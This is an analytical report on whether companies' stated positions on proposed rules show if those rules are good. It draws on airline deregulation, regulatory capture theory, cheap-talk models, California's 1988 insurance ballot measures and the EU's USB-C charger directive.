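# Whether companies' support for or opposition to a rule shows if the rule is good

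## What the rule of thumb says and when it could work

When a government proposes a rule for an industry, the companies it would bind usually say whether they want it. Journalists, campaigners and voters often treat these statements as evidence about the rule. They reason that a rule the companies fight must threaten something the companies should not have, so it is probably good, and that a rule they welcome must serve them, so it is probably bad. This report calls that inference the rule of thumb. It starts from a company's stated position, meaning what the company says in public, which can differ from what its lobbyists ask for and what it funds. People apply it to insurers, airlines and phone makers, and lately to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

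Apple's dispute with Australia illustrates the half about opposition. In late 2024 the Australian Treasury considered copying the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to let people install iPhone apps from outside its own store. Apple warned the government that this would be dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the warning "scaremongering" and "self-serving" and told Australia to go ahead. EFF had other reasons for liking the law, chiefly that Apple takes a 30% commission on most payments made through apps, while processing a payment in the EU costs under 1%. But EFF didn't count Apple's objection against the law at all, and seems almost to have treated it as a recommendation.

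Writers who distrust regulation in general are often suspicious of rules that companies welcome. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because a badly designed rule gives a few established companies a large benefit and spreads its cost thinly over everybody else. In the autumn of 2023, when the White House issued an executive order on AI and Britain held a summit on the subject, critics of AI regulation similarly argued that such rules would benefit only the biggest developers. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, which means steering rules or regulators towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's.

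Other people draw the opposite conclusion from a company's complaint. They reason that the company knows its business, so if it calls a rule unworkable, the rule probably is. Some of Dickinson's article supports this view too. He argues that legislatures cannot gather the local and fast-changing information that a finely tuned rule needs, and he cites a scholar who thinks agencies must turn to industry experts partly because they lack expertise of their own. The economist Bruce Yandle gives an example in his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*. American regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. Yandle says the plants could have controlled pollution just as well at much lower cost if regulators had set one target for the whole plant and let the managers decide how to meet it. A company that complained about the stack rule was therefore right,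 and it would have been a mistake to treat its complaint as a sign that the rule was good.

### Good compared with what

The company's point holds when the stack rule is compared with a plant-wide target, but the rule may still have been better than no limit on emissions. A rule is therefore good if, compared with a stated alternative, its benefits to everyone affected exceed its costs. The alternative may be no rule or another rule that could pass.

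"Everyone affected" includes the companies, their workers and their shareholders. A rule that only moves a dollar from a company to its customers has a net benefit of zero by this measure, though some people would favour it as fairer. Rules that lower an inflated price usually do more than transfer money, because people who could not afford the product start to buy it.

Whether a rule is good can depend on the alternative. Some U.S. federal bills include preemption, which means they would override state laws on the same matter. Such a bill can be better than having no law anywhere but worse than the state laws it would override. A company that supports the bill and a critic who opposes it may agree about what it would do and disagree only about what would happen without it.

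American airline regulation before 1978 shows how much work a proper comparison takes. Under a 1938 law, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly between any two cities and approved the fares. In February 1977 the General Accounting Office, the auditor of Congress, estimated what this cost passengers in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*. The auditors adapted a method developed by the economist Theodore Keeler. They first described an alternative in which airlines could enter or leave any route, set fares largely as they liked, and start up more easily. Then they adjusted the regulated airlines' costs for the changes competition would probably have brought, which were more seats in each aircraft, fewer empty seats, and more hours in the air. Finally, they added a normal return on capital. Keeler's guide for the cost adjustments had been Pacific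 Southwest Airways, which flew only within California and so was not regulated by the Board.

By that estimate, actual fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22% to 52% higher than less regulated airlines would have charged, and passengers overpaid by about $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO attributed the difference mainly to wasteful operation. The airlines could have charged less and still earned an average return, so lower fares would not have come only at shareholders' expense. But planes would have been fuller, and some routes would have had fewer flights. GAO offered the figures as orders of magnitude and said its study left a number of questions open about what would happen if Congress changed or ended the system.

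### Two things that need not move together

A company usually bases its position on a rule's private effect, which is what the rule does to the company's own profits and risks, including by helping or hurting its rivals. It does not usually go through an exercise like GAO's first. It counts benefits to strangers only where customers, courts or voters make those benefits affect its own profits or risks. Its position can therefore be evidence of the public benefit only where the public benefit and the private effect are linked.

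A company's opposition can be a sign that a rule is good or that it is bad. If a rule ends an overcharge, the company loses what its customers gain, so the better the rule, the harder the company fights it. If a rule requires forms that nobody reads, the company fights that too, but here its opposition serves the public interest, because the forms cost money and benefit no one. In other cases, the company's position has little to do with how good the rule is. A liability shield, for example, protects a company from lawsuits over specified harms if it meets set conditions. The company will tend to support the shield whether those conditions are demanding or empty, though the public may get a fair bargain in the first case and gives up its right to sue in exchange for nothing in the second.

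A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a signal appears when a rule is good than when it is bad. If companies oppose good rules twice as often as bad ones, opposition has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they oppose both equally often, the ratio is 1 and opposition carries no information. The odds that a rule is good after hearing from the companies equal the odds before hearing from them multiplied by the ratio.

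### A hundred proposals

In this hypothetical example, 60 of 100 proposed rules are good and 40 are bad. An observer who knows only this would give each rule a 60% chance of being good.

The rule of thumb would work in a hypothetical country where most rules move money from companies to customers. Suppose that 60 of its 100 rules are good, and that companies oppose 90% of the good rules and 60% of the bad ones. They then oppose 78 rules, of which 54 (69%) are good, and support 22, of which only 6 (27%) are good. Opposition is therefore a mildly good sign and support a bad one.

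In another country, 60 of 100 rules are good, and the bad ones are mostly costly paperwork. Companies oppose 38 of the 40 bad rules (95%) and 42 of the 60 good ones (70%). Of the 80 rules they oppose, 52.5% are good, which is less than the 60% the observer started with. Of the 20 they support, 18 are good, or 90%. The rule of thumb would mislead the observer here, because a rule is less likely to be good if companies oppose it and more likely to be good if they support it.

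| | Good rules opposed | Bad rules opposed | Likelihood ratio of opposition | Chance that an opposed rule is good | Likelihood ratio of support | Chance that a supported rule is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rules move money to customers | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 1.5 | 69% | 0.25 | 27% |
| Bad rules are mostly paperwork | 42 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 0.74 | 52.5% | 6 | 90% |

Companies complain about equally often in the two countries, 78 times in one and 80 in the other, so counting complaints would not tell a visitor which country they were in. The visitor would have to know what kinds of rule the legislature tends to pass. Learning that takes some study of the rules, which the rule of thumb was meant to make unnecessary.

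Opposition also moves the estimate much less than support does. Companies in both countries oppose nearly every rule, so one more objection adds little information. Support is rarer and moves the estimate down to 27% or up to 90%, depending on the country, so misjudging how companies' positions relate to a rule's quality leads to the largest error when a company supports a rule. An observer who thinks the two countries are equally likely should barely change the estimate in response to either position. Averaged over both countries, 61% of opposed rules and 57% of supported ones are good, compared with the starting estimate of 60%.

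### Rules that an industry asked for

George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* explains why a company might support a bad rule, and most later suspicion of such support rests on it. Stigler argued that an industry can make use of the state's power to coerce, which no company has. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which also has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He listed four favours that an industry may want: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is the least attractive when anyone can join the industry and claim a share. Stigler used this to explain America's oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to split it with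 newcomers.

Some of Stigler's evidence is hard to explain any other way. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck serves has no bearing on how much its weight wears the road. Stigler also found that states set stricter limits where railways relied on short hauls, the business they were losing to trucks, and looser limits where farmers had trucks and roads were good.

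Stigler argued that when an industry obtains a power of this sort, it gains less than the rest of the community loses. If all regulation were like that, an industry's support for a rule would be close to proof that the rule was bad.

Airlines fitted the theory well. The Board had not let any new trunk airline (a big long-distance carrier) start up since 1938. According to an article in a Caltech magazine, the airlines had lobbied for a couple of years to get such a regulator, and a lawyer for their trade body, the Air Transport Association, drafted the legislation.

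So when Congress took up bills in the 1970s to loosen the Board's control, the established companies mostly defended their regulator. At a round table with Senator Edward Kennedy, in the archive of the Cato Institute (1977), the moderator listed most major airlines, their financial advisers and organised labour as opponents. President Carter, former President Ford and a wide range of public interest groups supported the bills. *Airlines fly different directions on deregulation* (1977), an item in the staff newsletter of Piedmont Aviation, reported what the executives told the Senate. Frank Borman of Eastern expected that the bills would not lower fares. L. B. Maytag of National foresaw "vast uncertainty" and thought the existing law was sound. The smaller carriers' association worried that the trunk airlines would move into small and medium-sized markets, so it asked Congress to begin with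 the busiest routes only.

None of this is surprising if companies take positions based on how a rule affects them. GAO reported in its fare study that by then the regulator itself, the Board, no longer thought the existing form of regulation served the public interest.

Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. GAO's 2006 report *Airline Deregulation* found that the median fare fell almost 40% after inflation between 1980 and 2005, and that the average number of airlines competing on a route rose from 2.2 to 3.5. Fares fell less on short and little-used routes. Fares might also have fallen under the Board as aircraft improved, so the decline alone doesn't show that deregulation helped. But GAO also considered the alternative, and concluded that bringing back controls on entry and fares would probably undo much of what consumers had gained, which agrees with its 1977 estimate.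 Someone who knew only that most large airlines opposed the bills would have correctly guessed that the bills were good, because the old rules had protected the airlines from competition that helped their customers.

Stigler generalised from the airlines. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his article, with the line about acquired regulation as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which most people now associate with it. Stigler allowed that some rules hurt the industry, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, though he thought them exceptional.

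The economist Sam Peltzman later restated the theory in a less absolute form, and his version is a stronger objection to the rule of thumb. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains his view that rules may improve health or safety on balance and still shelter large companies. American law requires drug makers to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which big established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of the market. A large company might support either rule for selfish reasons, but that would not show whether patients or depositors are better off.

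### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals

While trying to get rid of regulations, Yandle discovered how much some companies like them. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed other agencies' proposed rules. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew quite a bit. He was more puzzled that industries did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes seemed afraid that he would succeed in removing them.

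Yandle's phrase for this, "Baptists and bootleggers", became standard. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists supply a public reason for a law that also benefits the bootleggers, and Yandle thought that regulation succeeds most often when a widespread public concern lets someone profit in this way.

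Bootleggers would want a Sunday closing law whether or not it did any good for families and public order, so a voter with no view on the law can learn little about those benefits from their support. A voter who rejected the law because bootleggers support it would still be letting them determine the vote. Their support does suggest that they expect customers on Sundays, which is evidence against the claim that the law will stop people drinking.

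The closing law did not bind the bootleggers, but a company can also profit from a rule that does bind it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant company can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive, even at some expense to itself. Broadly, this pays when the price the company can charge rises by more than its own average cost. They mention regulation as one way to do it, since a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless" to the company behind it. Selling below cost to ruin a competitor means losing money now in the hope of profits later, whereas raising rivals' costs pays off sooner because the rivals cut their output and the price rises at once.

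The same logic applies to a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether an AI developer follows its published safety plan or the law. If the audit costs $1 million, a developer with sales of $10 billion can easily afford it, while one with sales of $5 million may have to stop development. The large developer could sincerely consider the audit a sensible precaution and still gain from the burden it puts on the small one.

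A standard that burdens a company's rivals may or may not harm the public. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a strategy that raises costs and prices without increasing demand lowers total welfare. If demand also rises, as it might when a standard makes the product safer or easier to trust, the better product has to be weighed against the higher price, and consumers can benefit overall. A company's wish to burden its rivals doesn't show that the standard is worthless, but it is a good reason to ask who else could meet the standard and what it would cost them.

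### How much a company's word is worth

All this assumes that companies are honest about what they want and why, and they may not be. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it, so a speaker with a stake in the outcome may say whatever helps. Such statements can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If a demanding job would overwhelm her when her ability is low, and an easy job would bore her when it is high, she has every reason to tell the truth and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. A company that would be better off without a rule,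 whatever the rule's merits, is in this second situation when it calls the rule unworkable.

Most relations between companies and legislatures lie between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such cases and finds that an informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey some information, but only in coarse categories. The listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

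An invented example shows why the categories have to be coarse. Suppose a rule would cost a company between nothing and $100 million, with every figure equally likely, and the legislature will soften the rule more if it believes the cost is higher. The company wants the legislature to believe a figure $10 million above the true cost, but no higher, because it gains a little from the rule and does not want it softened away. Exact figures cannot work, because the legislature would subtract $10 million from whatever the company said, the company would add another $10 million in advance, and so on.

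Two vague statements can work. Suppose the legislature takes "modest" to mean a cost below $30 million and assumes $15 million, the middle of that range, and takes "heavy" to mean anything above $30 million and assumes $65 million. A company whose true cost is $20 million wants the legislature to believe the cost is $30 million. Saying "modest" produces an estimate $15 million too low for the company's purposes, and saying "heavy" produces one $35 million too high, so the company truthfully says "modest". At a true cost of exactly $30 million, the company is indifferent between the two words, which is why the line falls there. If the company wanted to exaggerate by $25 million or more, the legislature could learn nothing even from these two words.

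Spending money to oppose a rule is more credible evidence of a company's dislike than talking is. A company that spends $50 million to defeat a rule presumably expects to lose a good deal from it. But the spending only confirms how large the effect on the company would be. It doesn't change how that private effect relates to the public benefit.

Checking what companies say about a rule helps more, and many of their claims can be checked. During the debate over airline deregulation, the Air Transport Association forecast in a study that 1,198 routes, nearly 39% of the network, would be at risk of losing service without regulation. The industry is supposed to be best placed to make this sort of claim. A Senate subcommittee asked GAO to review the study, and GAO's *Comments On The Study*, published in 1977, found the methods and assumptions often faulty. The association had assumed that federal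 subsidies on 826 of the routes would end, but presented no data to support this. It got the other 372 from a computer model that required service between each pair of cities to pay for itself.

Airlines do not plan that way. The model classed the Baltimore to Washington route as unprofitable, yet five airlines flew it 26 times a day in May 1975, and 55% of the passengers stayed on the plane to another city. The association rejected GAO's conclusions and stood by its forecast. But airlines were still flying 352 of the 372 supposedly unprofitable routes that May, and they could have dropped all but two of those without asking the Board.

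## California's 1988 insurance ballot and the voters who followed the industry's position

Voters usually have less help than Congress, which could ask its auditor to check the airlines' forecast. In November 1988, California's ballot had 29 measures, including five competing ones on insurance, and many voters knew little about any of the five. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls. His survey is the most direct test of what people gain from knowing an industry's position.

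Car insurance had become much more expensive. Premiums in California rose from $4.3 billion in 1984 to $7.3 billion in 1987, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation*, which criticizes Proposition 103, the measure that won. Insurers broadly supported two of the five insurance measures on the ballot. Proposition 104 would have limited damages and introduced no-fault insurance, under which injured drivers claim mainly from their own insurer. Proposition 106 would have capped lawyers' percentage fees. Trial lawyers responded with Proposition 100, which would have cancelled those limits if it won more votes. Proposition 101 would have restricted injury claims in return for lower premiums.

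Proposition 103 came from Voter Revolt, a group run by the consumer campaigner Harvey Rosenfield, and was backed by Ralph Nader, the country's best-known consumer advocate. It required insurers to cut their rates to 20% below their November 1987 level and to get an elected commissioner's approval for later changes. They also had to base car insurance prices mainly on driving record, mileage and experience, and less on where the driver lived.

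The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign. *$23 a Vote* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) cites official figures of $55.87 million spent for Proposition 104 alone, compared with just over $3 million spent by supporters of Proposition 103. John Crosby, who headed the industry's campaign, said the spending was small compared with the $4 billion insurers stood to lose in the first year under 103. Only 103 passed, with 51% of the vote, while 104 got 25%.

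### The exit poll

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) examined whether badly informed voters could vote as if they were well informed. He asked voters which of the five ballot measures would enact each of four policies, such as no-fault insurance and discounts for good drivers. Seven of the 20 possible links between a policy and a measure were real. He counted voters who scored at least 10 as well informed. He also recorded whether voters knew the insurance industry's position on each measure.

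He then compared two groups of low scorers with the voters who knew both the content and the industry's position. The gap in voting was 0 to 2.4 percentage points for low scorers who knew the industry's position, and 8 to 49 points for those who didn't.

The match was close partly because of the scoring. A re-analysis of Lupia's data, written for the article's 25th anniversary, found that voters earned points for leaving boxes blank, because a blank counted as a correct "no". Someone who left every box blank could have scored 13 and passed as well informed, while someone who ticked "don't know" got no points. Nearly half of the simulated voters who guessed at random also passed. The re-analysis instead gave a point for each correct link, subtracted one for each wrong link, and ignored blanks.

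| Measure | Knew the industry's position: original gap | Same group, rescored | Knew neither: original gap | Same group, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 49.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 |

*Gaps in percentage points from voters who knew both the content and the industry's position.*

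With the corrected score, the gaps for voters who knew the industry's position grow to between 3 and 8 points, but they are still far smaller than the gaps for voters who knew neither. Lupia's main finding therefore holds in a weaker form.

But the standard group knew the industry's position too. Voters who knew what the measures contained but not where the industry stood were further from the standard than voters who knew only where it stood. On Proposition 106 they were 26 points away by the original score. So the industry's position seems to have turned well-informed voters against the industry as well. People who knew it were more likely to support Propositions 100 and 103 and less likely to support 106. *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests*, in the Los Angeles Times, called the result a sign that Californians hated insurers even more than lawyers. If that dislike had led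 everyone to a bad choice, voters who knew only the industry's position would have matched the standard group just as well.

Lupia calls a voter competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. That is a sensible definition for a study of voting, but a voter can meet it whether or not the rule she chooses is good.

A later exit poll used a different standard and got a less encouraging result. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* (Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, 2010) reports on California's Proposition 7 of 2008, which would have required utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities paid for most of the almost $30 million campaign against it. Student volunteers interviewed 1,002 voters in San Diego. Early in the interview, they asked whether people wanted substantially more renewable power even if electricity cost more. Some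 minutes later, they asked how people had voted and whether they knew the utilities' position, along with two factual questions about the measure.

About 26% voted against their own stated preference. Most of them wanted more renewable power but voted no, perhaps because they were wary of a complicated measure. Neither knowing that the utilities opposed it nor knowing the facts measurably affected how well people's votes matched their preferences.

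This evidence against Lupia is weaker than it first appears. Only 2.4% of the voters in the analysis answered all three knowledge questions correctly, so the estimates for the best informed are very uncertain. Burnett and colleagues also concede that Proposition 7 may have been poor policy, so a supporter of renewable power could have had good reason to reject it. Still, the industry's position helped voters in Lupia's study and did not detectably help those in Burnett's, though each study covered only one election in one city.

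### When an interested speaker is worth listening to

Lupia and McCubbins worked out in the 1990s when a listener can learn from someone with a stake in the decision. Lupia's slides *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) set out the model. A voter has to choose between two options, and a speaker tells her which is better. The speaker may lie, and she is unsure what he wants and how much he knows. If his advice is cheap talk, he can persuade her only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and may know something she doesn't. She can rely on his advice only if she is right about that.

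A penalty for lying can make up for a lack of shared interests if it is larger than what the speaker would gain from the lie. It can also help if somebody might check what he says, or if speaking takes money or effort. Suppose a well-informed adviser has only a 30% chance of sharing the voter's interests, so she should ignore him if she has only his word. If there is also a 50% chance that a checker will replace whatever he says with the truth, she hears the truth 65% of the time, which is the half that the checker handles plus 30% of the rest. If the two options looked equally good to her beforehand, she now does better by following the advice.

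They tested this in laboratory coin-toss experiments. One subject, the adviser, said "heads" or "tails" to another, the predictor, who earned a dollar for each correct prediction. Hidden die rolls decided whether the adviser earned money from the predictor's success or failure, and whether the adviser had seen the coin. In some rounds the experimenters fined advisers for lying, charged them for speaking, or added a chance that their advice would be checked. The model predicted that people would follow advice and choose well when the fine or the chance of checking was large enough. Burnett and colleagues describe the experiments as further support for Lupia's theory.

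The voters who used the insurers' position to choose Proposition 103 did not think the industry shared their interests, so they voted against what it wanted. This works only while the industry is open about what it wants. If insurers know that voters will reject whatever they recommend, they gain by recommending the opposite of what they want, or by getting someone else to speak for them.

### Hiding the industry's position

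In the last days of the campaign, ten insurers paid $87,500 towards a mailing of more than 200,000 pieces to homes in South Los Angeles, where Propositions 100 and 103 seemed popular. The Los Angeles Times' *Allegations of Fake Mailings Arise in High-Priced Insurance Contests* reported that the mailing said 103 would "benefit mostly insurance companies", which nobody on any side had suggested before. The mailing also opposed the insurers' own Propositions 101 and 104, apparently to look independent. A reader who believed it and voted against whatever insurers seemed to support would have voted against 103, as the insurers wanted. The man who prepared the mailing denied knowing that insurers were paying for it.

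Other mailings hid their sponsor but did not misstate its position. Registered Democrats received a "California Democratic Voter Manual" that endorsed Democratic candidates, supported 104 and 106, and opposed 100 and 103. Its return address was the insurance campaign's headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Slate Mailers*. Republicans received a mailing presented as the governor's official recommendations, which reported his opposition to 100 and 103 but omitted his opposition to the three measures that insurers backed. The industry's campaign coordinator replied that Nader's allies had pioneered such mailings. The industry also channelled money through organisations that appeared pro-consumer.

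The trial lawyers used the same trick. Their committee advertised as the "Consumer Insurance Reform Coalition", though the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 100 Backers Change Their Name* reported that trial lawyers gave at least 72% of its early money. The committee changed its name after the insurers' side complained to the state's campaign regulator.

California law already required a committee to put its sponsor in its name. In April 1988 the California Fair Political Practices Commission (1988) approved "Citizens For No-Fault, Sponsored by the California Insurers" as the name of the industry's main committee. Insurers also had to report their contributions, and reporters used those reports to trace the South Los Angeles mailing. These rules provide the kind of checking the model requires, but they help only voters who see the sponsor's name or read the newspaper before they vote.

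It is hard to say how many votes the concealment changed. A poll published that week had Proposition 103 ahead by 49% to 37%, and it won by only two points, so most of the undecided voters probably voted against it. But those voters had also seen a lot of openly sponsored advertising. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) showed that sensible voters without reliable cues can end up voting for the result they like least, which gives wealthy interests a reason to hide the cues.

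Businesses in California continued to disguise their role in ballot campaigns. Consumer Watchdog (2018), the present name of Rosenfield's organisation, describes a business alliance that bought the name "Voter Revolt" for $3 million and used it to promote three later ballot measures. According to an internal memo it cites, the name would confuse the public about who was behind them. Rosenfield's group is not neutral here, but the case shows why voters should look up who is paying rather than rely on a familiar name.

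### What Proposition 103 did

Insurers said before the vote that the rate cuts would bankrupt many companies. The cuts were much smaller than the measure had promised. In May 1989 the state Supreme Court ruled that insurers were entitled to a fair return, and nearly all of them, about 450, asked for exemptions. The commissioner ordered seven large companies to cut rates, mostly by less than 6% for car insurance, and even those cuts stalled, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 103* (1990). Hunter, Feltner and Heller (2013), who admire the law, count $1.43 billion in refunds to more than seven million policyholders by 2002. That is a little over a third of the loss Crosby had predicted for insurers in the first year.

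Another of the industry's objections was better supported: that many people's premiums would rise if companies could no longer price by neighbourhood. The Los Angeles Times article *Nader Named in Insurers' Latest Assault on Prop. 103* reports that Nader's side called this false. The Legislative Analyst's Office later roughly estimated that giving less weight to location would, by itself, raise average premiums in all but three counties. The counties with increases had 7.4 million vehicles, and those with decreases had 4 million. A well-informed driver in a rural county therefore had a reason to vote against Proposition 103 that a driver in Los Angeles did not. Jaffee and Russell (1998), in *The Causes and Consequences of Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry*, found more support for the proposition in counties where premiums were high. This could reflect self-interest or a feeling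 that the differences in premiums were unfair.

Estimates disagree even on whether the law helped or hurt drivers in the long run. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) credits it with saving Californians $154 billion on car insurance by 2015, assuming that premiums would otherwise have grown at the national average rate. But car insurance in California was unusually expensive in 1988 after years of rising litigation, and prices might have partly come back down without the law. An insurers' association quoted by Insurance Journal (2013) attributes the decline in premiums to court decisions, safer roads and cars, and seat belts.

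Critics compare premiums with the cost of claims instead. Four insurers' associations commissioned *Analysis of the Consumer Federation of America Report "Why Not The Best?"* (Appel, 2001), which found that the law had no meaningful effect on costs and that drivers might have overpaid by $8.6 billion to $13 billion over a decade. The International Center for Law & Economics applied other states' ratio of premiums to claims to California and estimated the overpayment at nearly $25 billion. This method accounts better for falling claims, but it leaves out any savings the law produced by reducing claims, for example by rewarding careful driving.

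The $154 billion figure looks far too high in light of a broader comparison. Brookings' *Deregulating Property Liability Insurance* describes a study of all fifty states over 25 years, which found that regulating insurance prices does not significantly lower them in the long run and generally makes insurance harder to get. Jaffee and Russell had found that the net effect on welfare is unclear in theory, because lower premiums can bring uninsured drivers into the market, but prices that don't match risk lead some people to buy too little insurance and others too much.

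The law also covers home insurance, where its recent record looks worse. Insurers had to base wildfire charges on average losses over the previous 20 years and could not use models of future fires. After heavy losses in the fires of 2017 and 2018, many stopped renewing policies. By September 2023, companies with 63% of the market had announced plans to limit or stop writing new policies. The fires would have strained any system, but a rule that held prices below the expected cost of claims gave insurers another reason to leave.

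Insurers' opposition to Proposition 103 wasn't enough to show that the law was good. They expected to lose billions, and policyholders did get refunds, but the evidence doesn't show that Californians as a whole came out ahead. In 2025 an insurance agent proposed a ballot measure to repeal the law, and the industry's national association told reporters that it was "reserving judgment" (LAist, 2025). The agent later withdrew the measure in a deal with Consumer Watchdog, which dropped a rival measure, and Proposition 103 stayed in force.

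## Apple's opposition to the European USB-C charging rule

The European Union's common-charger law is easier to trace than Proposition 103, because Apple was the only phone maker that had to redesign its phones around a different port. Apple argued against the law for years, which by the rule of thumb would have counted in the law's favour.

### From a voluntary agreement to a directive

In 2009 Europeans were charging their phones with about 30 kinds of charger. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, got the major manufacturers to sign a voluntary agreement on a common connector, micro-USB. The number of kinds soon fell to three. But the agreement let a company keep its own connector if it made an adaptor available, and Apple used this exception. In 2012 it introduced Lightning, a small plug that works either way up, and kept it on new iPhones for the next decade.

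The agreement expired in 2014. In March 2018 the industry proposed a new one based on USB-C, the successor to micro-USB. It required a cable to have a USB-C plug only at the charger end, so Apple could have kept its own plug at the phone end. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) judged this proposal unsatisfactory, and in September 2021 the Commission proposed a law. "We gave industry plenty of time to come up with their own solutions," said Margrethe Vestager, the EU's digital and antitrust chief (Fortune, 2021).

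The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) requires a USB-C port on phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other devices that charge by cable. Devices that charge at more than 15 watts must also support USB Power Delivery, a common fast-charging protocol. Sellers who offer a device with a charger must also offer it without one, and a label must show how much power the device needs.

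These rules took effect for phones and most other devices on 28 December 2024, and for laptops on 28 April 2026. According to heise online's *Notebooks will be required to charge via USB-C*, most laptop makers had adapted by then, and some very powerful models may keep other plugs. A separate regulation covers the chargers themselves from 14 December 2028. According to heise online's *From 2028*, they will need at least one USB-C port and a detachable cable, and the Commission expects this to save consumers around €100 million a year by 2035.

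### What Apple said and what it stood to lose

Apple's main objection was that requiring a single connector "stifles innovation rather than encouraging it", according to a statement quoted in Computing. *Apple strongly criticises EU plan to simplify chargers for electronic devices* (Agence Europe, 2021) reports that the company also told the Commission in its formal reply that the law would create more waste by making some older devices obsolete sooner. Apple had also argued that the industry was already moving to USB-C and didn't need a law, according to Digital Trends.

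The last two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the iPhone was going to move to USB-C anyway, its owners' Lightning cables would still have become useless without a law, just later.

Apple also paid for a study, *United in Diversity* (Basalisco, Dahlberg et al., 2019). It estimated that Lightning and USB-C had been worth €14 billion to EU consumers between 2012 and 2018, based on the discount people would want before accepting a phone with an older connector. It also estimated that consumers would lose €1.5 billion if a single mandatory connector delayed the next improvement by three years, and compared this loss with an environmental benefit of only €13 million. The three-year delay is an assumption, though, and the comparison leaves out what people would save by buying cheaper cables.

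Those savings were a large part of what the companies selling the cables would lose. The Commission found that cables with a company's own plug cost up to 1.8 times as much as cables with USB-C at both ends. People whose phones needed such cables also bought more cables, 0.73 each over two years compared with an average of 0.51. Other companies paid royalties to make accessories for these connectors, but the Commission couldn't estimate how much because manufacturers did not supply the data. It also thought that owning accessories that fit only one brand discourages people from switching to another.

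Apple's certification of accessories worried at least one member of the European Parliament even after the law passed. Złotowski (2023), in *Certification of USB-C accessories and EU legislation on the common charger*, asked the Commission about media reports that the next iPhone would charge more slowly with cables Apple had not approved. The directive largely rules this out, because a phone must charge with any cable that meets the standard, and any extra charging protocol must leave USB Power Delivery fully working, whichever charger the owner uses.

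The rest of the package threatened Apple much less. Apple had already stopped including power adapters with new iPhones in October 2020. Copenhagen Economics, the consultancy behind the 2019 study, took a similar position in *A common sense approach to the ‘common charger’ proposed EU regulation*. It expected selling devices without chargers, common fast charging and better labels to help consumers and the environment, and objected only to the common port on the device.

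### Companies that already used USB-C

Most other manufacturers used USB-C on their mid-range and expensive phones. Many cheap phones still had micro-USB, but the Commission expected nearly all of them to switch by 2024 without a law. One might expect these manufacturers to welcome the rule as a way to raise a rival's costs.

As a group, manufacturers told the Commission that they preferred no law, would accept the rules on fast charging and on selling devices without chargers as a fallback, and opposed every package that included a common port. Industry views were more divided in a 2019 consultation, where 35% of industry respondents thought regulation was necessary, 29% wanted an industry-led agreement and 32% opposed further action.

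Companies that already used USB-C also had a stake in the rule, though a smaller one than Apple's. The Commission expected people to buy fewer spare cables, and a common port would stop any of these companies from later building a business around its own plug.

### Forecasts and results

The Commission estimated that chargers account for 11,000 tonnes of waste a year in the EU, or 0.3% of all electronic waste. DIGIT reported 51,000 tonnes. The law was expected to cut charger waste by about 980 tonnes a year, a small fraction of either total. The Commission also forecast that consumers would save €246 million a year, which EUbusiness gave as €250 million, or about 55 cents per person.

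The forecasts look different when the common port is separated from the other measures.

| Measures | Charger waste per year | Consumers' savings per year | Change in sellers' turnover per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common port only | +280 tonnes | €620 million | −€440 million |
| Fast charging, labels and charger-free sales, but no common port | −1,048 tonnes | −€35 million | +€273 million |
| All of these (the option chosen) | −980 tonnes | €246 million | +€105 million |

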